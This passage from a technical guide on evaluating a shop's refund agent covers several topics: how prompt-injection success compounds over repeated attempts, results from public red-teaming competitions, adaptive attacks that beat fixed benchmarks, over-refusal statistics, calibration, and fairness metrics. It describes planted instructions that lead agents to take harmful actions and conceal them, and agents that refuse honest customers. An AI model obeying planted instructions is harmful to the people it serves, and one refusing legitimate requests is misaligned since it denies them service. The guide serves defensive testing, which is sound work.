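If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 22% in 25 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵) and 63% in 100. A 1% success rate per attempt is therefore not reassuring if the attacker can keep trying.

In practice, the rate usually climbs more slowly than this formula predicts. When CAISI repeated its attacks on the five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had been independent, with a 57% chance of success, the average would have reached practically 100%.

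The likely reason is that attempts succeeded much more often on some tasks than on others, so a failed first attempt at a task was a sign that the second would probably fail too. Attempts at any single task could still have been independent. A task with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 72% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, and a task with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 22% chance. A few such tasks are enough to hold the average down to 80%.

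The same pattern appears in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent in 110 environments, with ten attack attempts in each and its extra safeguards switched off. Attackers succeeded in 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.6%). If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have produced at least one success in about 26 environments, but all 29 successes came from only ten environments.

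The shop therefore can't calculate its risk after 25 attempts from a test with one attempt per scenario. It has to make 25 attempts on each scenario and cluster the results by scenario when it calculates a margin of error, as it does with repeated trials of a golden task.

### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of two large competitions that invited the public to attack agents. In one month, participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) led to policy violations. The organisers then made a benchmark out of strong attacks from the competition. These attacks had a success rate close to 100% against every agent the organisers tested.

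*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which covered only planted instructions. Gray Swan, a security company, organised it with AI developers and the US and UK government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

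The results look much worse when counted per scenario. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that call tools, as the shop's agent does, were more vulnerable on average than agents that write code or operate a computer.

Several choices in the design affect these rates, and they don't all push in the same direction.

- Attackers had unusually good information. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this.
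- They had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to what the agent did.
- In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For the shop, a refund to a thief is a loss whether or not the agent mentions it.
- The total number of attempts included drafts that participants never submitted for judging, which lowers the rate.

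Effort was also uneven, since participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the rates, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking and most models drew a similar number of attackers. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. The models are about a year old.

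The most useful lesson for the shop is that a list of attacks collected from a weak model can make a stronger one look safe. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by one of the partners, says the results support tests that keep changing as attackers do.

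### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

The number of scenarios in which a list of known attacks beats the agent is a lower bound on the number in which it can be beaten. Each successful attack proves that the agent can fail in that scenario, but an agent that resists every attack on the list may still fail against others. If the list beats the agent in four of 40 scenarios, an attacker with the same access who is free to invent new attacks could beat it in at least those four, and possibly in all 40.

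CAISI's 2025 experiments showed that this bound can be far below the true value. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the target system in detail.

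Two years later, the models are much stronger, but changing the attacker can still overturn the result. The two automated attackers in the Fable 5.1 card come from Gray Swan, and both had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the results for models using extended reasoning, without the safeguards that look for planted instructions.

| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
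|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 was second best against the first attacker and worst against the stronger one, so a team that relied on the first test alone could have chosen the model badly.

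These rates shouldn't alarm the shop too much. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic regards the stronger one as a stress test under far more permissive conditions than real ones. CAISI's design, with tasks held back, gives better evidence of what would happen on a system the attacker hasn't practised on.

The row for Fable 5.1 reflects two models, because a safety filter redirected many of its requests to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger attacker came from a reply by Opus 4.8. If the shop's provider also redirects requests, the battery tests a mixture of models. The shop should log which model answered each request.

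Even a fixed benchmark changes when its owner adds attacks. Gray Swan maintains one based on its competitions. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder, July 2026) reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 on this benchmark after 15 attempts. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks included in the results. A change in the test settings may also explain some of the rise. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% overall and 0.0% on tool-calling scenarios.

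That 0.0% means only that the attacks on the list, which people developed against other models, didn't work. The rule of three can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the risk from this score, because attackers choose whichever attack works best instead of sampling from a list. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated by the company's latest models, which is why OpenAI trained a model to invent attacks.

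The lower bound applies to which scenarios an attacker with the same access could beat, not to how often attacks will succeed once the agent is in use, because a list of proven attacks could easily succeed more often than the average fraudster. Dziemian and colleagues call their competition's rates an upper bound because the attackers knew so much, but that is fair only for attackers who are no more skilled or patient than the participants.

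Developers' figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one place, using known attacks on the model's connections to other services, and gave a score where higher is better. The shop can use system cards to shortlist models, but it still has to test its own agent against attacks.

### Budgeting an adaptive test

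In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds and tries something else. Such a test could continue indefinitely, so the plan should state how many attempts the attacker gets per scenario, how much time and information the attacker has, and when the test stops.

Published budgets vary widely. CAISI used 25 attempts per task. Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment for its browser agent in the Opus 4.5 period, and its September 2026 tests used 10 to 200 per scenario. Chen and colleagues spent more than 16,000 hours of expert time and $120,000 in model fees, but they were building a benchmark for 14 industries.

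The shop can base its budget on what a real attacker could do. Few people would spend a month trying to get one $100 refund, but an attack that works can be reused and shared. Suppose filling the empty cells brings the battery to 60 scenarios, 15 of them in cells with high severity scores. The shop could allow 200 attempts at each of those 15 and 25 at each of the other 45, for a total of 4,125. Software can make most of these attempts. Two people who didn't build the agent could then spend a few days on the 15 severe scenarios, since they may find weaknesses the software misses.

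It makes sense to develop the attacks on some scenarios and measure them on others, as CAISI did. If the team then fixes a weakness, the attacks that exploited it become regression tests. They can't show that the fix works against other attacks, so the attackers need a fresh budget to try to get around it.

The team should test the complete system, including any filters and limits outside the model, since that is what attackers will face. It can also test with the safeguards off to see how much they contribute. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards that inspect tool results, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 57% to 13% per attempt, but the attacker still beat 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts. Safeguards like these would help the shop a lot against someone who tries once but very little against someone who can try 200 times unnoticed, so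 the shop also needs to detect repeated attempts and block the account.

Results should always appear with the attack budget, as in "Attackers with 200 attempts per scenario obtained another customer's data in one of 15 scenarios." Readers can't interpret a claim like "The agent is 99% secure" on its own. Whether a single successful attack should stop the launch is part of the release decision.

### Testing harmless requests that look like attacks

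An agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score on the adversarial battery. The shop therefore also has to measure over-refusal, which is how often the agent refuses legitimate requests.

Anthropic tests coding agents with 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones on similar subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and runs each request ten times. The September results for Fable 5.1 are listed under Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer restrictions.

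| Model | Permitted requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

With only 61 requests of each kind, the smaller differences may be noise. Still, Opus 5 was both the most helpful and the least likely to refuse malicious requests, and Anthropic describes the same combination in the newer Opus 5.5. By contrast, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much better than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious requests but more likely to refuse legitimate ones. A team that looked at only one column would mistake this trade-off for progress. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed more of the permitted ones.

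The shop can write a harmless twin for each attack scenario. For example:

- A customer writes "Please ignore my last message, I gave you the wrong order number."
- A customer who has passed the identity check asks which address the shop has on file for her.
- The note stored with an order reads "Do not open until Friday."

All of these should end in normal service, and the team can grade them like golden tasks, with a required final state.

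The scenarios with planted instructions need a similar check, because the customer in them is honest. Suppose Dana asks for a $40 refund on a broken kettle, and someone has planted instructions in the notes on her order. If the agent notices the instructions and ends the chat, the attack fails, but Dana doesn't get her refund. The grader should record separately whether the attack succeeded and whether Dana got her refund.

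Over-refusal can affect more people than attacks do. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 chats are attacks and 500 are honest but look suspicious. If the agent refuses 10% of the suspicious ones, the shop turns away 50 honest customers to guard against 10 attackers. The plan should therefore limit the refusal rate on the harmless twins as well as the attack success rate.

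## Does the agent's confidence match its success?

The shop wants its agent to finish easy refunds alone and pass doubtful ones to staff. Requests above $100 or outside the written policy go to staff anyway, but the agent can also pick the wrong item or misread a delivery date on a $40 refund. If the agent states how likely it is to get each case right, the shop can set a threshold, let the agent handle cases above it and send the rest to staff. A calibration plot compares the agent's stated confidence with how often it succeeded, which shows whether that confidence is accurate enough to use this way.

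### Building the plot

Because a refund is hard to take back, the evaluation harness pauses the agent just before it pays one or closes a case without paying. The harness asks the agent for the probability that the case will meet the task's pass criterion, and records the answer before any grading. The agent then continues, however low the answer. If low-confidence cases went to staff during the test, the team wouldn't find out how the agent would have handled them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to switch off controls like this handover or correct for their effect.

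Evaluators should ask the agent for its confidence at the same point in every trial. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by looking up documents, and asked it at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. At the first step, its confidence was 17 percentage points too low on average. In the few runs that reached a sixth step, it was 32 points too high. Pooling all the steps gave an average error of 0.125, which hid the change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

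Next, the team sorts the trials into groups of similar confidence, called bins. Each bin becomes one point on the plot, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. A point on the diagonal means that the two match, and a point below it means that the agent was overconfident. Suppose the 200 golden tasks, with one trial each, give these results:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval for the success rate |
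|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 120 | 114 | 95% | 89.5% to 97.7% |
| 90% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| 85% | 30 | 23 | 77% | 59% to 88% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success, with each bin weighted by its share of the tasks:

ECE = sum over bins of (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |success rate − average confidence|

For the shop, that is 0.60 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.083, or about 0.04. All three points lie below the diagonal, so the whole error is overconfidence, and it equals the difference between the average confidence (94%) and the overall success rate (90%). The team should also report the direction of each gap, which the formula discards, because overconfidence leads to bad refunds while underconfidence only sends staff more cases than necessary.

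### Why a low error is not enough

Suppose a second agent also passes 180 of the 200 tasks but states 90% confidence every time. Its plot has a single point, exactly on the diagonal, and its ECE is zero. But the shop can't use the agent's confidence to tell which cases it will get wrong, because the confidence is the same for every case.

The missing property is discrimination, which the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first agent scores 0.69 and the second 0.5. AUROC can't replace ECE because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, an agent that inflated all its confidences by the same amount would keep the same AUROC. Calibration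 and discrimination can also change separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that calibration improved in newer models but discrimination did not consistently improve.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better. The first agent scores 0.087 and the second 0.090. The first agent's score is 0.090 for the success rate alone (0.9 × 0.1), plus 0.002 for miscalibration, minus 0.005 for separating bins with high success rates from bins with low ones. Any agent that usually succeeds will have a low Brier score, so the score means little until the team compares it with the score of a constant guess.

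A degenerate result like the second agent's can happen by accident. Lin and colleagues tested an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B on simulated household tasks, where its AUROC was 0.29, meaning it tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. A standard correction fitted to past results cut its ECE from 0.65 to almost zero, but only by replacing its estimates with nearly the same number every time. A team that looked at ECE alone would have ranked this correction the best of the four methods compared.

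### Setting the handover threshold

A risk-coverage curve shows what the shop gains by handing staff the cases the agent is least confident about. Coverage is the share of cases the agent keeps, and risk is the failure rate among them. To price each point on the curve, suppose a failed case costs the shop $30 on average, a handover takes $4 of staff time, and staff get 2% of cases wrong. A handover then costs $4.60 on average, including $0.60 for staff errors.

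| Cases the agent keeps | Coverage | Risk | Cost for 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10.0% (20 of 200) | $600 |
| Confidence of 90% or more | 85% | 7.6% (13 of 170) | $528 |
| Confidence of 98% | 60% | 5.0% (6 of 120) | $548 |
| None | 0% | – | $920 |

The cheapest policy is to hand over only the 85% group. This follows the rule that Lin and colleagues take from research on deferring to experts, which is to hand over a case when the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Here, that means any case with a failure risk above about 15% ($4.60 / $30).

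Taking the agent's stated confidence at face value would have led the shop to the wrong policy. Confidence of 85% implies a 15% risk of failure, which costs an average of $4.50 per case, so the agent should keep those cases. But 23% of them failed, which raised the average cost to about $7 per case and made handing them over the better choice. No threshold helps with the agent that always states 90%, because the shop can only hand over every case or none.

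Some failures shouldn't be assigned a cost. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) is a framework for deciding when a deployed system should use more computation or call a person. It assigns a cost to failures such as a mistaken refund, but sets a hard limit on the probability of harms such as disclosing sensitive personal data. No saving elsewhere can make up for exceeding that limit. It also separates writing from acting, so an assistant might draft the explanation of a refund without having permission to issue the refund. The shop could likewise set a lower threshold for answering questions than for paying money.

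The curve also doesn't show whether staff can keep up with the handovers. At 10,000 refunds a month, a 15% handover rate gives them 1,500 extra cases, and customers wait if staff fall behind. A handover isn't always the best response to doubt. When the agent is unsure which of two orders the customer means, asking the customer takes less work than involving staff.

### Asking the agent

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask for one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at different stages of the work, using 100 difficult programming tasks and three then-leading models. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the files but not run them. It gave its estimate before the work began, at three points during it, or after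 seeing the finished code. In a further version, it was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC: before / after / bug search | ECE: before / after / bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |

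All the estimates in the table were far too high. Always guessing the model's actual success rate would have given a better Brier score than any of them. For GPT-5.2-Codex, that constant guess would have scored 0.23, while the agent's best score was 0.31.

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, and the code failed. But with 100 tasks, the intervals are wide (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it), so the difference could be due to chance.

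Asking Claude to estimate its chance of success during the work didn't help much. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). If an agent with that pattern handed over cases when its confidence dropped, it would hand over many it was about to solve.

The bug search gave the lowest calibration error for every model, but it cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary review. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad code, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad code, as the shop would want, but neither result was statistically significant.

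The shop shouldn't expect gaps of 40 points, because these models are about a year old and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average. But newer models can be overconfident too. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues gave their 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 72% correctly and was overconfident at every step.

Telling the agent about its past mistakes may not fix its overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that many models failed to learn from past successes and failures in their context, although Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident. Adjusting the agent's stated confidence outside the model is more dependable.

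### Other sources of confidence

A second approach runs the same case several times and treats agreement between the runs as confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* on simulated customer service, including a retail domain close to the shop's. Each of five models, mostly small ones, ran every task once for the result and three more times to measure agreement. On the retail tasks, checking whether the runs used the same set of tools gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the model. Asking the model whether it had succeeded, and using the probability it gave to "True" as confidence, gave between 0.59 and 0.71. On the airline tasks, the same question gave between 0.23 and 0.66, so for some models it was worse than guessing.

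The probabilities a model assigns to its own words were the least dependable measure of confidence, though they cost nothing extra where the provider reveals them. For one model on the telecom tasks, AUROC dropped from 0.73 to 0.23 when the researchers used the first turn's probability instead of the average over all turns. They conclude that no method is reliable everywhere and that each deployment needs its own validation.

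The shop can measure agreement between full runs only in testing, because it can't replay a real customer four times as it can a simulated one. With a live customer, it could only regenerate the agent's next action and check whether the action stays the same. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with one model on the airline tasks, AUROC reached at most 0.59.

A third approach trains a separate model on transcripts with known results. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 statistics from the agent's word probabilities, such as how they change from step to step, and use them in a simple logistic regression. It worked with only 100 to 400 labelled runs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59. The researchers scored each run after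 it had finished, so a shop that needs a confidence score before issuing the refund would have to test the method on partial transcripts.

Another option is to train the agent itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small open model for stating, at every step, a confidence close to the eventual result. On simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't do this.

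Any of these methods is worth using only if it beats a simple rule. When Lin and colleagues tested another agent on the household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53. Hathidara likewise found that step count and output length together matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. For the shop, the rule might be "hand over every gift-card refund". If the agent's confidence only identifies gift-card cases, the rule does the same job and is easier to check.

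The shop's best starting point is probably to ask the agent for its confidence just before the refund, and to tell it to look for mistakes first. This doesn't require repeated conversations or access to word probabilities. The team can compare this method with the simple rule on development tasks and choose one before the final run.

### How much of the plot is luck?

Even a perfectly calibrated agent will have some measured error, because success rates in small bins vary by chance. If the shop's agent had true success rates of exactly 98%, 90% and 85% in the three bins, its ECE would still average about 0.02 on 200 tasks. The measured 0.04 is a little higher than chance would usually produce. This is consistent with the first table, where only the 98% group's stated confidence lies outside its interval, and only slightly.

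More bins make this worse. With ten bins of 20 tasks and success rates near 90%, a perfectly calibrated agent would have an average ECE of about 0.05. But too few bins can hide real errors. If an agent states 99% confidence on half the tasks and 81% on the other half, and succeeds 90% of the time on both, its ECE is 0.09 when the halves are in separate bins and zero when they share one.

Many papers use ten bins of equal width, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. The shop's agent rarely states less than 80%, so nearly all its tasks would fall in the top two bins. Bins with equal numbers of tasks would work better here, and three to five are enough for 200 tasks. The plan should specify the bins in advance, because Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method ranks first. The team can also simulate a perfectly calibrated agent on the same bins to see how much error to expect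 by chance.

With five trials per task, the team again has to cluster the results by task. For ECE or AUROC, it draws 200 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all five trials of each, recalculates the measure, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The width of the AUROC interval depends mostly on the number of failures. The worked example has only 20 failures, so the interval for its AUROC of 0.69 runs from about 0.57 to 0.81.

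### Correcting the numbers

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with a success rate estimated from past cases. In the worked example, the shop would replace "98%" with 95%, "90%" with 86% and "85%" with 77%. If the confidence values are more varied, the team can fit a smooth curve (Platt scaling) or a step function that never decreases (isotonic regression).

The team has to fit the correction to separate data. If it used the same 200 tasks to fit the correction and measure the error, the error would be exactly zero, because the correction would have set each bin's confidence to that bin's success rate. The shop can fit the correction to the extra tasks it wrote for tuning and keep the golden tasks for the check. About 100 to 400 labelled runs seem reasonable, judging by the transcript-based models.

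Neither kind of correction can improve discrimination, because both leave the order of the cases unchanged apart from creating ties. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the AUROC of the corrected estimates was only 0.58, so they matched the agent's success rate on average but barely distinguished the tasks it completed from those it failed.

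A correction can also stop working when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the 120 tasks at 98% confidence consist of 100 simple refunds, of which 98 succeed, and 20 gift-card refunds, of which 16 succeed, giving the 95% success rate on the plot. If gift-card refunds made up half of these cases in January, the success rate at the same stated confidence would fall to 89%, even though the agent hadn't changed. Averaging across cases can also hide poor calibration for one group of customers, so the fairness tests have to check each group separately.

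When Zhang and colleagues trained their transcript model on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, its ECE was 0.50. A version trained on the harder set had an ECE of 0.03. Both had an AUROC of about 0.64, so they ranked runs equally well, but the first version's confidence estimates were badly wrong. Moving between two similar sets of factual questions did no harm. The team should therefore plot common case types separately where it has enough tasks, weight them by their expected share of real traffic, and refit the correction when that share or the agent's model changes.

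### A pass criterion for the shop

Before the final run, the team uses development tasks to fix the wording of the question, the bins, the correction and the threshold, which the costs above put at a corrected confidence of 85%. The agent then attempts each of the 200 golden tasks five times, with confidence-based handovers switched off. The shop lets the agent's confidence decide handovers only if it meets four conditions, with every 95% interval calculated by resampling whole tasks:

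- Among the trials at or above the threshold, the interval for the failure rate lies entirely below 10%.
- The threshold would hand over no more than 20% of all trials.
- The interval for the average corrected confidence minus the success rate lies entirely below five percentage points.
- The interval for AUROC lies entirely above 0.5.

With one trial per task, the agent in the example would fail the first condition. Of the 170 cases it kept, it got 13 wrong (7.6%, with an interval from 4.5% to 12.6%). Five trials per task could bring the upper end just under 10%, but only if most of the failures vary from run to run.

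An agent that fails these conditions may still be usable. The shop would ignore its stated confidence and decide which types of case to hand over based on their failure rates in the golden tasks. The identity check and the $100 limit stay in the payments system either way, so the agent can't override them, however confident it is.

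## How is unequal treatment across protected groups tested?

The shop can test for unequal treatment in two ways. It can run the same case under different names, and if the agent's behaviour changes, that would show what US lawyers call disparate treatment. It can also compare the agent's errors between groups across many realistic cases, which can reveal disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group.

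### What could differ between customers

| What could differ | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refund decision | One customer gets $40 back and another gets store credit | Share of due refunds that the agent pays |
| Identity check | The agent asks one customer for a second proof | Proofs requested per chat |
| Handover | Routine cases from one group go to staff | Share of chats handed over |
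| Number of turns | One customer has to answer three extra questions | Customer messages before the outcome |
| Waiting time | One customer waits a day for staff | Time from first message to outcome |
| Tone | The agent sounds suspicious | Staff ratings, with the customer's name hidden |

The golden tasks detect only some unequal treatment. A task passes if the agent pays the right refund, even if it first asks the customer for extra proof. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hiring, lending and medical triage, records how often a model asks for more information before deciding the same case for different groups.

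The team should decide how large a difference counts as a problem before anyone sees which group it affects. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander (2026) asked members of the public which disparities in agents' everyday decisions mattered most. Participants often treated a disparity as a real trait of the group and judged whether it seemed plausible, sometimes relying on their own stereotypes. The shop's reviewers could make the same mistake.

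### Identifying groups when the agent never sees the attribute

The shop's database has no field for race or religion, but a customer's name or way of writing can suggest either. Before release, the shop invents its test customers, so it can choose their names and writing styles without affecting anyone's privacy. To measure differences in treatment among real customers after release, it would have to find out or guess each customer's group.

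| Signal | What weakens the test | Privacy problem with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Name | It also suggests social class, age and familiarity | A guess about ethnic origin is sensitive, and often wrong |
| Dialect | Invented examples can become caricatures or change the meaning of the request | Someone has to analyse how customers write |
| Language | The model may simply be worse at that language | The shop may end up using language to guess nationality |
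| Stated facts, such as "I'm 78" or "I use a screen reader" | Few customers mention them | Customers said it to get help, and may not expect the shop to study it |
| Answers to a voluntary survey | People who answer may differ from those who don't | The shop has to store and protect the answers |

Names are the usual way to signal race, but they never signal race alone. Morla and colleagues checked the names they used and found that the intended race was almost always clear, but the suggested social class varied with race. The relevant groups depend on the country. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring, uses 400 first names from five ethnic groups and also examines Indian surnames associated with caste.

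A result for one signal of group membership may not hold for another. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, cite earlier research in which models responded more kindly when someone's group was stated explicitly than when it was conveyed indirectly. A test that uses only statements like "I am Black" could therefore miss a bias against customers who write in African American English.

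EU law specially protects data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and health data would cover most disabilities. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, added in July 2026, allows the shop to use such data to detect and correct serious bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The shop has to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed the data. Since invented customers are enough for most tests before release, the shop would struggle to justify using real customers' data at that stage. If it later sent labelled chats to an outside company's judge model, it could also break the rule against sharing the data.

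### Six measures for the same refunds

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refund requests from each of two groups, and staff then establish which refunds were due. Group A's parcels pass through a depot where goods are often broken, so half of its requests are valid, compared with a fifth of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Due, and the agent pays | 400 | 160 |
| Due, but the agent refuses | 100 | 40 |
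| Not due, but the agent pays | 100 | 40 |
| Not due, and the agent refuses | 400 | 760 |

- **Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in both groups. The agent approves 50% of group A's requests and 20% of group B's, so it fails.
- **The four-fifths ratio** divides the lower approval rate by the higher one. Here it is 20/50, or 0.40. US guidelines on hiring from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.
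- **Equal opportunity** requires that customers who are owed a refund have the same chance of getting it. The chance is 80% in both groups, so the agent passes.
- **Equalised odds** adds that customers who are not owed a refund must also have the same chance of getting one. The chance is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, so the agent fails.
- **Predictive parity** requires the same precision, which is the share of paid refunds that were due. It is 80% in both groups, so the agent passes.
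- **Calibration within groups** requires stated confidence to match the success rate in each group separately. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence on 200 other cases and gets 180 right. The overall calibration plot would look perfect, even if the agent got 141 of 150 right for native English speakers (94%) and 39 of 50 for everyone else (78%).

### Why an agent can't satisfy all of them

The results for the two groups are mixed because their base rates (the share of each group's requests that are due) differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) expresses the reason as an identity.

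For one group, let p be the base rate, v the precision, m the miss rate (the share of due refunds that the agent refuses) and f the false-positive rate (the share of undue requests that it pays). Of all requests, a share p(1 − m) are due and paid, and a share (1 − p)f are undue but paid. Precision is the first share divided by the total paid:

v = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Multiplying out and solving for f gives

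f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ between them. Different base rates therefore force different false-positive rates, unless the agent never pays an undue refund or never pays a due one. With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2:

- Group A, with a base rate of 50%: f = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B, with a base rate of 20%: f = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%

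The team could equalise the false-positive rates only by letting precision or the miss rate differ. A more accurate agent would reduce the conflict. With a precision of 0.98 and a miss rate of 0.02 in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 2% and 0.5%.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In data from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and the tool had roughly equal precision for both groups, its error rates had to differ. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

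### Choosing a measure by the harm

A false positive in court can lead to a longer sentence, but in the shop it gives a customer $40 they don't deserve. The team should therefore choose its measure by asking which error hurts the customer.

For refund decisions, the main harm is refusing someone who is owed money, so the shop should compare how often this happens to customers in each group who are owed a refund. This is the equal opportunity measure. For extra identity checks, the harm is treating honest customers as suspects, so the shop should compare how often that happens in each group. If the agent's stated confidence decides which cases go to staff, the shop needs calibration within groups, meaning that the confidence matches actual accuracy in each group. Demographic parity makes most sense for benefits with no right answer, such as a $5 goodwill voucher.

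The four-fifths ratio is a poor choice for a task that usually succeeds. If the agent pays customers in one group 95% of the refunds they are due and those in another group 80%, it refuses the second group four times as often, but the ratio is 0.84, which passes the 0.8 threshold.

None of these measures can establish whether the agent is fair. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and notes that a tool can meet a chosen criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it. For instance, if the shop required a photo of every broken item, the agent could apply the rule correctly every time and customers who can't easily take photos would still lose their refunds.

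### Paired tests and their limits

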